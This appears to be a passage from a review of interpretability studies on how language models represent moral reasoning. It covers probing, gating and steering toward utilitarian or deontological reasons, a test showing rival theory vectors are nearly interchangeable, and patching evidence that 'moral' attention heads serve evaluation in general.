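The probe got three more of the 32 questions right than the single-word classifier did. Shi reports a larger margin of 15.6 percentage points, but that compares the probe with a weaker classifier. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probe about 19% of the time, and a list of keywords scored higher than the probe.

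In a second check, the probe was trained on all but one source of questions and tested on the one left out. It was at least 90% accurate on three of the four sources, which shows that it doesn't depend on particular scenarios. However, those three sources use much the same phrases to signal the framing. In the fourth, the deontology subset of ETHICS, both framings begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Some sources also contain more questions of one framing than the other, so a probe could partly predict the framing from the source.

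For these reasons, Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning that a question invites. Shi chose the terms "rule-based" and "consequence-based" because the experiment doesn't test commitments such as adding up welfare across people. Two further results support this caution. Removing both directions at one layer had almost no selective effect on verdicts, so the model doesn't depend on them there. When prompts favoured neither framing, scores on the framing direction did not predict which kind of reasoning the model produced (r = −0.056). However, the reported p-value implies only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

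### Finding and gating a branch

Yuan and colleagues started from a different idea. If a model can justify a verdict in either deontological or utilitarian terms, there may be places in the network where processing for the two theories runs together and then separates. They looked for these places in three chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and used them to control which theory the model invokes:

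1. **Find shared attention heads.** Attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output to predict labels from the deontology subset of ETHICS, and another to predict labels from the utilitarian subset. They looked for heads that did well on both.
2. **Find units for each theory.** Yuan and colleagues compared the input weights of each unit in a layer's neural network with the vector that the model uses to output the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". Units with an unusually good match count as belonging to that theory.
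3. **Locate branch points.** A layer is a branch point if it has shared heads but the two theories' units are not the same.
4. **Gate the unwanted branch.** To favour utilitarianism, they recompute the units that belong only to deontology as if the shared heads had produced no output. All other units work as usual, and the gated ones still receive information from other heads.

The first two steps are weaker evidence about ethical theories than their names suggest. The utilitarian labels only record which of two situations is more pleasant, as in Xu and colleagues' study.

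The units are even less specific. In Llama-2, a unit qualified if its match to the word was at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average. About 31% of values in a normal distribution meet that condition, whatever the word. Yuan and colleagues found that 30.6% of units qualified for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. If the two sets were unrelated, about 9% of all units would be in both, and about 10% are. Almost any two unrelated words would produce branches like these, so evidence that the branches matter for moral reasoning has to come from the effects of gating them.

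For that test, Yuan and colleagues used summaries of 495 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason that began "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". The researchers measured the probability of the first token of each theory's name after "From a":

U = P(utilitarianism) / (P(utilitarianism) + P(deontology))

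| Model | U without gating | U with deontology gated | U with utilitarianism gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Gating worked as intended in Llama and Yi. In Vicuna, gating deontology lowered U by 20 points. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but U should have risen. Gating the same number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of branch.

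### Setting the weights

Gating can only push a model towards one theory or the other. To set intermediate weights, Yuan and colleagues ran both gated versions of each model on thousands of other dilemmas and recorded the hidden states at each branch point. They then looked for a pair of directions with Common Spatial Patterns, a method from the analysis of brain signals. It finds the direction w that maximises

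(variance of the utilitarian states along w) / (variance of the deontological states along w)

and the direction that minimises it. The first becomes the utilitarian direction u and the second the deontological direction d. Suppose that the utilitarian states have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while the deontological states have the reverse. The ratio is then 4 along the first axis and 1/4 along the second, so u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). Unlike the difference of means, this method compares how much the states vary.

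A user chooses a utilitarian weight α and a deontological weight 1 − α. As the model writes each token, the method changes the hidden state h so that

exp(k u·h) / (exp(k u·h) + exp(k d·h)) = α

where k is a scaling constant, set to 1 in the experiments. Many changes would satisfy this equation, and Yuan and colleagues use the smallest. With a = d − u, it is

Δh = [(1/k) ln((1 − α)/α) − a·h] a / |a|²

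With h = (2, 3) in the example above, the left-hand side of the first equation is about 0.27. For a setting of 70%, ln(0.3/0.7) is about −0.85, and the formula gives Δh ≈ (0.92, −0.92). The new state is about (2.92, 2.08), for which the left-hand side is 0.70.

The equation only guarantees the right numbers inside the model. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the model's output matched them at eleven settings from 0% to 100%, and compared their method with three others. The first states the desired weights in the prompt. The second steers the attention heads that best predict the ETHICS labels. The third steers a single layer, using directions taken from prompts that name a theory. The table gives the mean U at the 70% setting and the average error, in percentage points, over all settings.

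| Method | Llama at 70% | Vicuna at 70% | Average error, Llama | Average error, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 90.8% | 99.4% | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Best attention heads | 77.0% | 97.5% | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Single layer | 60.8% | 92.8% | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 76.7% | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The method was clearly the most accurate, and it largely preserved the models' performance in arithmetic, general knowledge and translation. For Vicuna, the dial alone could not distinguish settings above 50% from those below, so the researchers gated one branch first and then adjusted the weights. The average error for Yi was 8.6 points.

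### Reasons that come after the verdict

U measures which theory a model's answer names, but an answer can name a theory without applying it. Human raters judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81 of 100 sampled answers from Llama and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. The results don't show how often steering changed the verdict, so a model could have given the same verdicts at every setting and changed only its explanations.

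In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether models give their reasons before or after choosing, using only what the models write. They gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological, such as treating everyone equally. The consequentialist share of reasons minus the deontological share averaged 0.05 when models reasoned first and 0.23 when they chose first. Models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first.

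Classifying written reasons works on closed models and on reasoning in the model's own words. But Samway and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always base their answers on the reasons they write. Shi and Yuan and colleagues can intervene on the internal process, but they measure much narrower outputs, such as the odds of a "yes" or the name of a theory.

In a test that doesn't rely on theory names, Yuan and colleagues also asked Llama which principle should take priority in general: (A) never violating rights or duties, or (B) maximising welfare even if that sometimes violates a right. With the dial at 70%, it chose B in 72.7% of 495 attempts. This suggests that the dial affects more than vocabulary. However, the utilitarian option was always labelled B, so a push towards the letter B would have the same effect.

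### What a dial set to 70% shows

The dial shows that someone outside the model can control how often it gives utilitarian reasons. The user chooses the 70%, and the formula imposes it by replacing the state's existing value of a·h with a chosen one. The result at that point would therefore be the same whether the state had leaned towards utilitarianism, deontology or neither. A similar dial could presumably make a model answer in French 70% of the time and in German otherwise, which would not show which language the model would use more often without the dial.

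A weighting read from the untouched model with the same equation would depend on k, which the researchers chose. In the example, h = (2, 3) gave a utilitarian weight of 0.27, but the same state would give 0.12 with k = 2.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses such a state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined steering vectors that make models change a verb's tense or translate a word. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's hidden states when it was and wasn't performing the task. Inserting the hidden state that the model naturally produces at that layer had almost no effect. Yuan and colleagues make the smallest edit that satisfies their equation, so their edits may be less extreme, but it is still unclear whether the model normally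 uses the states they produce. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) points out that neither Yuan and colleagues nor Shi used a vector for a rival framing as a control.

It's also unclear whether the steered model weighs two theories within a single case. At the higher settings, U was often close to 100% for individual dilemmas, so an average of 70% can combine many dilemmas where the model almost certainly names utilitarianism with others where it probably names deontology. That would be closer to giving utilitarian reasons in seven cases out of ten than to giving welfare a weight of 0.7 in every case.

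Only the figures without steering reflect the model's own tendencies, and they vary with the dilemmas. Llama's average U was 62.5% on the Reddit dilemmas but 42.7% on a second collection of everyday dilemmas. Llama may simply name whichever theory offers the more natural explanation for each case, which would not require a general weighting of the two.

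## Whether vectors for rival theories have different effects

A steering vector built for utilitarianism can change a model's answers without making them more utilitarian. It might increase moral reasoning of any kind, in which case a vector built for Kantian deontology would have the same effect. Two studies from 2026 tested whether vectors for rival theories can replace one another.

### Distinct directions with similar effects

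Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan followed their probing study with *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which examines six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, in 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It considers two simple possibilities. Each system might have its own subspace, meaning a separate set of directions in the space of hidden states, or all six might share a single axis of endorsement, running from rejection to approval.

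The researchers found that the models use one shared, low-dimensional "endorsement" subspace of the hidden state for moral judgment. Each ethical system has its own direction in that subspace, but one system's direction can substitute for another's when the researchers intervene on the model.

A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose that the shared subspace has three dimensions, the first of which encodes approval, and that the directions are

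deontology: (3, 1, 0)  utilitarianism: (3, 0, 1)

Suppose the vectors for two rival theories are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.9. A probe with weights (0, 1, −1) tells them apart perfectly, giving the first a score of 1 and the second a score of −1. But if the rest of the model uses only the first entry to reach a verdict, adding either vector raises approval by 3. The hidden states then contain a difference between the theories that doesn't affect the verdict.

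In the real models, the substitution was asymmetric and depended on the target system. The example would behave this way if utilitarian judgments also depended on the third entry, with weights (1, 0, 0.5). The utilitarian vector would then change utilitarian judgments by 3.5 and the deontological vector would change them by 3, but both would still change deontological judgments by the same amount.

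Steering changed the models' endorsement and their emphasis on particular systems at comparable rates, and the steered models still reasoned with several systems. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan also conclude that a defence that monitors a single moral direction can miss an attack along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace.

The subspace is already present in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference learning, where it learns from judgments about which answers are better. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped the subspace, but later preference learning did not. Shi found a link between rules and permission in Qwen and tentatively attributed it to human feedback. If that link lies in the same subspace, the example answers are a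 more likely source.

### A rival vector as the control

Xu and Sun devised a formal test of substitution using Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces.

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. This shows that the vector does more than disturb the model, but a random vector has nothing to do with ethics or following instructions, so a Kantian vector could outperform it merely by making answers more theoretical. A utilitarian vector built in the same way should also make answers more theoretical, so comparing the two controls for that effect. If the utilitarian vector makes answers just as Kantian, the label "Kantian" is misleading.

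The competing-target test, as Xu and Sun call it, works as follows:

1. **Build matched vectors.** Give the model moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction, which asks only for a decision and brief reasons. Then give it the same dilemmas with an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, including a definition. Record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, after layer 20 of 32, and subtract the neutral state from the Kantian one. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the Kantian vector. Build the utilitarian vector from the same dilemmas in the same way.
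2. **Steer with each vector.** Add it at layer 20, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer.
3. **Score every answer for both theories.** Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, awards 0 to 2 points for using the theory's standard, 0 to 2 for applying it to the situation and 0 to 2 for how well it supports the conclusion. The total divided by 6 is the score.
4. **Compare the two vectors on the same scores.** As a positive control, do the same with the two written instructions, which should produce a clear difference if the scoring works.

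These invented scores show what the test can detect:

| Intervention | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a random vector | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Kantian instruction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Compared with a random vector, the Kantian vector looks successful, since it raises the Kantian score by 0.15. But the utilitarian vector raises it just as much. Xu and Sun define the specificity of a pair of vectors as

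S = ½ [(Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)) + (Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K))]

where Y_K(v_U), for example, is the Kantian score when the researchers add the utilitarian vector. In the table, S is 0 for the vectors and 0.8 for the instructions. Averaging over both theories prevents a vector from passing merely because it is stronger. If the Kantian vector raised both scores to 0.75, it would beat its rival by 0.10 on the Kantian score, but the utilitarian vector would lose to it by 0.10 on the utilitarian score, and S would still be 0.

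A small measured difference could be due to imprecise data, so Xu and Sun set a margin in advance. The margin is 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale, which they also treat as the smallest useful gain. They count two vectors as equivalent for practical purposes only if the upper end of the 95% uncertainty range for S is below this margin.

### Results on 32 situations

Xu and Sun tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the first eight situations, none of which they had used to build the vectors, they tried three ways of computing the vectors at two strengths. All six combinations fell below the margin in every model. They then repeated one combination, the average difference at the higher strength, on 24 more situations. The table gives the results for all 32:

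| Model | S for the written instructions | S for the vectors | Upper bound for the vectors | Pairs of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The instructions separated the theories almost completely, but the vectors hardly separated them at all. In a third of cases, Qwen gave the same answer word for word with the Kantian vector as with the utilitarian one. These matches don't depend on how anyone scores the answers. But many of these answers also matched the unsteered one, which suggests that the vectors were too weak to have any effect in those cases.

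In one example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student and follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to talk to the student, citing fairness, due process and possible harm to an innocent student. This answer scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. When instructed to apply Kantian deontology, OLMo made the same choice but argued that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal law. This answer scored 1.00 for Kantianism and 0.00 for utilitarianism. Steering with either theory's vector barely changed the original answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

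The utilitarian score of 0.83 seems too high, because the unsteered answer mentions harm but never compares total welfare. It also means a Kantian vector could have raised the Kantian score by at most 0.17. Most of the instruction's effect came from removing the other theory's reasons, so a vector that made an answer a little more Kantian without removing anything might go undetected.

No humans checked the scores, but Xu and Sun had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, score some of the answers again. Its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34, and its utilitarian scores at 0.43 to 0.68. The two sets of scores also differed on whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen. But in every model, both sets supported the conclusion that instructions separate the theories and these vectors don't.

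### The part that the two vectors share

The geometry of the vectors offers an explanation. Any two vectors can be written in terms of a shared part s and a separating part d:

v_K = s + d  v_U = s − d

Adding these equations gives s = (v_K + v_U)/2, and subtracting them gives d = (v_K − v_U)/2. If both vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, their dot product is r²c, and the squared length of d is

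|d|² = (|v_K|² + |v_U|² − 2 v_K·v_U) / 4 = (2r² − 2r²c) / 4 = r²(1 − c)/2

The length of d as a fraction of the whole vector is therefore

ρ = |d|/r = √((1 − c)/2)

The parts s and d are perpendicular, because s·d = (|v_K|² − |v_U|²)/4 = 0, so their squared lengths add up to r². If c = 0.87, then ρ² = 0.13/2 = 0.065 and ρ ≈ 0.25. So d, the part that separates the theories, has 6.5% of the squared length, and s, the shared part, has the other 93.5%. Xu and Sun measured mean cosines close to 0.87, at 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo.

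Suppose the effects of steering are proportional to the size of the edit. Adding a vector v then moves an answer towards Kantian and away from utilitarian reasons by g·v, for some fixed vector g. The Kantian vector moves answers towards its own theory by g·s + g·d, and the utilitarian vector moves them towards its own theory by −g·v_U = −g·s + g·d. The specificity S is the average of the two, which is g·d because the shared part cancels, even if it favours one theory. With c = 0.87, the pair separates the theories only about a quarter as well as an edit of the same length made entirely along d.

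To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun then measured how an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical theory changes the hidden states. At every layer, s was closer to this change than to the one produced by a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and for Scanlon's and Gauthier's theories had the same dominant component. The shared part therefore seems to represent mainly the instruction to apply some theory.

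The request isn't specific to ethics. Instructions to adopt an economic or a legal perspective also have a large part in common, and the cosine between that part and s was about 0.7. This also suggests that s is different from the endorsement subspace in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, since an instruction to reason like an economist doesn't express approval of any act. Comparing s with that subspace in the same model would settle whether they differ.

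The part of the vectors that distinguishes Kantian from utilitarian theory is small but real. Xu and Sun analysed the variation among 16 vectors per model, built from different dilemmas and with the instruction before or after the dilemma. The choice of theory by itself accounted for about 4% to 6% of the vectors' squared length, but rarely for more than 0.2% when the Kantian and utilitarian labels were randomly swapped. Features common to both theories, such as the position of the instruction and the source of the dilemma, accounted for 16% to 26%. A probe could easily learn to recognise the theory from such vectors, even though the theory affects them less than these shared features do.

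### Stronger vectors and a test with tone

The vectors in the main experiment were weak. At the higher strength, they were between a sixth and a half as long as the average change that the written instruction makes to the hidden state. On the held-out situations, none improved its own theory's score enough to be useful. Two vectors that have very little effect will pass any test of equivalence, so the results at greater strengths matter more.

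Xu and Sun therefore repeated the test on the first eight situations, with the vectors scaled to the full length of the instruction's effect and to twice that length. For comparison, they built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way and scored the answers for tone.

| Model | S for theories, full length | S for theories, double length | S for tones, full length | S for tones, double length |
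|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

When doubled in length, the tone vectors passed the test in all three models. Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and S was between 25% and 40% of its value for written instructions about tone. The method can therefore produce vectors with distinct effects, and the test can detect those effects.

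The theory vectors did worse, but these results are less conclusive than those at low strength. With only eight situations, the uncertainty at full length extended above the margin in OLMo and Qwen, so equivalence held only in Llama. OLMo's 0.14 at double length is above the margin and not far below its 0.22 for tones. But at that length the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the pair passed only because the Kantian vector lowered it further. The quality of the answers also fell by more than Xu and Sun allow.

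The difference between tones and theories is consistent with the geometry. The cosine between the two tone vectors was 0.2 to 0.5, so by the formula for ρ, the separating part accounts for 25% to 40% of the squared length. The difference may also arise because tone is easier to control by adding the same vector at every token. A model can sound more cheerful by choosing more cheerful words, whereas applying a theory requires working out what it implies about the facts of the case.

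### Steering along the separating part alone

Xu and Sun removed the shared part by steering with the average difference between the hidden states under the two theories' instructions, which points along d. At its full length, this vector recovered only about a tenth of the separation that the written instructions achieve, so the shared part is not the only obstacle. Random vectors as long as the original theory vectors produced just as much separation, because disturbances of that size lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one.

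Larger edits along d recovered 25% to 40% of the instructions' effect while the answers remained coherent and faithful to the facts. Random vectors of similar length recovered at most an eighth, so this part of the effect seems to depend on the theory. At eight times the natural length, the edit recovered just under half of the effect in Llama and Qwen, but the quality of their answers fell too far. OLMo kept writing until it reached the length limit.

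Xu and Sun also tried an edit specific to each dilemma, the difference between the model's hidden states under the two instructions for that dilemma. At full length, this edit again recovered about a tenth. A poor fit between the new dilemma and a direction averaged over other dilemmas therefore does not explain the low recovery.

Another experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's. The researchers ran the model with the neutral instruction but replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token, at every layer, with its state under the Kantian or the utilitarian instruction. The model's probabilities for the first word of the answer were the same as if it had been given that instruction, but the rest of the answer didn't follow the instruction. S was at most 0.02, and in 16 of 48 cases the two patches led to identical answers.

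This can happen because attention lets each new token of the answer also draw on the tokens of the instruction. In the patched run, those tokens still contain the neutral instruction, so only one token carries the Kantian or utilitarian state. The written instruction evidently affects the answer through many tokens at once.

The vectors failed even though the models applied each theory when told to. The models therefore have the information needed to apply the theories, but it may be spread across the tokens of the instruction and the dilemma. Shi's probes and the earlier probes for the five ETHICS subsets read only the last token.

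### Gating, framing and trained edits

How much these results count against the positive steering results depends on how closely Xu and Sun followed the methods that produced the positive ones. They did not reproduce Shi's experiment or Yuan and colleagues' gating, and they scored the reasons given in free-form answers rather than verdicts or the names of theories.

Shi's framing direction separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. Both kinds of question ask for a particular style of reasoning, so the effect of asking for any particular style should largely cancel out, which makes the direction more like d than like v_K. The fact that the shared part dominates is therefore not a direct objection to it. But Shi used only random vectors as controls, and adding the direction raised acceptance under both framings. A stronger control would be a direction that separates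 two other kinds of question, such as those that mention the law and those that mention public opinion. If that direction shifted verdicts by as much, the effect would have little to do with rules and consequences in particular.

Xu and Sun's further criticism, that Yuan and colleagues lack a competing control, is less convincing because gating deontology and gating utilitarianism are matched interventions. In Llama and Yi, the two gates shifted the choice of theory name in opposite directions. In Vicuna, however, both gates made the model name utilitarianism less often, one much more than the other. This resembles OLMo's result at double length, where both vectors pushed in the same direction by different amounts.

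Yuan and colleagues' measure, U, also excludes a general push towards theory, because doubling the probability of naming each theory would leave U unchanged. Their results are therefore good evidence of separate control over which theory Llama and Yi name. However, they did not score how far each answer applies each theory. Human raters judged whether each reason matched the named theory, but not whether it also matched the other one.

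A comparison by Yuan and colleagues supports the view that vectors taken from instructions are a poor way to control which theory a model favours. They replaced the directions from gated runs with directions from prompts that name each theory, applied at the same branch points. In Llama, the average error rose from 2.2 to 38.7 percentage points, and the model favoured utilitarianism about half the time even when they set the utilitarian weight to zero. Directions from such prompts did better at a single well-chosen layer, with an error of 9.7 points, so the source of the directions does not explain all of the error.

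The choice of layer had less effect in the tests by Xu and Sun. They tried 24 combinations of model, layer and strength, and only one, at layer 26 in Llama, reached the margin. Vectors at neighbouring layers did not. The S at layer 26 was 0.09, about a tenth of the S obtained with instructions.

The equivalence result is thus well supported for one common kind of steering, in which researchers take a vector from an instruction to apply a theory and add it fairly weakly at one layer. The result covers two theories, in English, in models of similar size. Gating or edits trained for the purpose might still separate the reasons as well as the names. One such trained edit, prefix tuning, learns a set of artificial token states that the model can attend to as if they came before the prompt. Unlike a vector added at a single layer, a prefix could influence the answer through several tokens, as a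 written instruction does. Xu and Sun mention prefix tuning but did not test it.

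## Whether the components behind a moral verdict are specifically moral

Steering shows that adding a vector can change a model's verdict, but not which parts of the model produce the verdict when nobody intervenes. To find those parts, researchers replace the output of one component at a time and check whether the verdict changes. A component whose replacement changes the verdict may still not be specific to morality, because it might contribute whenever the model judges anything as good or bad.

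### Three readings of a "moral" component

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), tests this with unusually close controls. Take the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". It is about a moral matter, it asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and it contains the word "morally". If a component affects whether the model continues with "justified" or "wrong", there are three possible explanations:

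- **Moral content:** the component responds to matters such as harm, honesty and fairness.
- **Normative judgment:** it contributes to judging conduct by any standard, including good manners.
- **The cue word:** it responds to "morally", whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Some treat moral judgment as a domain of its own, while others treat it as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct.

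To distinguish between the explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by some standard.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking the child | 80 |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting a tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent | 37 |
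| Etiquette | Greeting the host of a party | Avoiding the host | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming the hedges of a mansion | Hacking the hedges | 24 |
| Epistemic (evidence and reasoning) | Verifying a statistic before citing it | Trusting the statistic | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after a drought | 40 |

These 227 pairs were selected from 242 that five annotators rated without knowing the intended categories. A pair was kept only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other norm, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

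Each pair appears in two main prompts. Both start with the same two example sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tire bad. The phrase then follows, ending with "is morally" in one prompt and just "is" in the other. Liga and colleagues ran the prompts on seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Activation patching on one pair

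The model's verdict on a phrase is a single number, S. It is the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. Suppose that S is 0.5 for comforting the child and −0.3 for mocking the child. (These numbers are invented.) The model's preference for the better version is then 0.8. Activation patching measures how much each attention head contributes:

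1. Run the model on the sentence about comforting, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the sentence about mocking, but replace the output of one head with the recorded one. The two sentences have the same number of tokens, so every position has a counterpart.
3. Compare the new S with the original. If it is −0.1 instead of −0.3, the head's effect on this pair is 0.2.
4. Restore the head and repeat the procedure for every other head in the model.

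Liga and colleagues then convert each effect e into a share:

share of head h = |eₕ| / Σ |eⱼ|

where the sum runs over all heads. If the absolute effects sum to 2, the head above has a share of 0.1. The effects can sum to more than the preference of 0.8, because each is measured with all the other heads in place.

Most attention heads can appear specifically moral if the comparison doesn't control for sentence endings and answer words. In an earlier comparison with descriptive pairs, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on moral pairs, but the descriptive pairs also had different endings and answer words. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that shared their endings and answer words, the average effect was nearly the same for the two sets.

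### One set of heads for many norms

Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that differed most between moral and descriptive pairs. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' average share for moral pairs by their average share for pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to moral content, this ratio would be well above 1. Pooled over the 14 models, it was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference.

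The cue word "morally" does not explain the heads' role either. Without it in the prompt, they still had four to five times the share that ten randomly chosen heads had.

Patching shows that the heads can change a verdict. To test whether verdicts depend on them, Liga and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, which removes any information about the particular phrase. The table gives the median drop in the preference for the better version.

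| Test items | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| Pairs about other norms | 28% | 21% |

Removing the ten heads had a larger effect on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half of them labelled acceptable. It reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random sets of ten heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The heads therefore matter for ordinary moral sentences that the researchers did not write.

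These heads matter less consistently when the answer isn't an evaluative word. Liga and colleagues also had the models choose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B. Removing the heads weakened the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24%, but the effect was larger than that of removing every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. Most of the preference also survives without these ten heads, so something specific to morality could still be found elsewhere. To look for it, Liga and colleagues chose new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the cue word, these heads were hardly more selective for moral pairs than heads chosen on other norms were for those norms.

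"Normative" may itself be too narrow a description. The original ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs, as one would expect if they specialised in judging conduct. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests, so Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue word, the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on the new pairs as on pairs about norms, although the new pairs don't involve judging anyone's conduct. The heads therefore seem to help evaluate what is good or bad for people in general.

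Equal shares don't prove that the heads do the same thing for each norm, because a head's output is a vector that could carry moral information in one case and information about manners in another. The hidden states provide some evidence against this possibility. The direction from unacceptable to acceptable versions raises both moral and non-moral evaluations. It is similar whether the researchers compute it from moral pairs or from pairs about other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94.

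These results aren't evidence of which ethical theory, if any, a model follows, because the main theories agree about pairs like these. A utilitarian might expect misfortune and wrongdoing to share a mechanism, but so might anyone who thinks both are bad.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues used 14 autoencoders trained on seven of the models and found 37 to 222 features in each that separated moral pairs from neutral ones. They then swapped the last words of the prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the average activation of 91 such features.

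| Subject of the phrase | Original ending | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 (a neutral phrase) | 0.096 ("morally") |

The features responded mostly to the prompt's last word, and much less to whether the phrase before it was moral. The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. When the prompt ended in "morally", descriptive phrases produced 70% to 99% as much activation as moral ones. When it ended in "is", activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with "morally".

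This matters for studies that identify moral features by their effects. Yu and colleagues steered four models with the ten features most closely associated with each moral foundation. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the features shifted questionnaire answers more than the foundation's own direction did. This is good evidence that the features influence answers, but it doesn't show what activates them in ordinary text. Changing the words while keeping the subject fixed, and changing the subject while keeping the words fixed, would help to find out.

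The autoencoders also miss most of what distinguishes the two versions of a pair. Let d be the difference between the two hidden states and d̂ the difference between the autoencoder's approximations of them. The quality of the match is

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

A perfect match scores 1, and predicting no difference scores 0. With the cue word, the average score was below 0 for 13 of the 14 autoencoders, so the features reveal little about how the models themselves distinguish comforting from mocking.

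### Information about the kind of norm

The models do distinguish moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then had them complete phrases followed by "is a matter of". Each model gave the annotators' choice the highest probability among the words for the five standards, such as "morality" and "manners", on 81% to 92% of the prompts. Guessing would match the annotators on 20%.

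Liga and colleagues also tested whether this information affects verdicts when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they used a Jacobian lens, which approximates the remaining layers by a linear function to estimate which words a hidden state makes the model likely to produce. The lens gives a direction for moral words such as "ethics". They removed this direction from the hidden state at the last token, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and other preferences fell by less or not at all.

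The information is therefore easy to decode, but editing it changed the verdict only slightly. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers edited only one token at one layer, and later layers can still use information from the tokens before it.

Being able to decode the relevant standard from a component's output is a poor guide to what the component does. A linear classifier identified the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten selected heads, but it did equally well with ten random heads, which contribute far less to the verdict.

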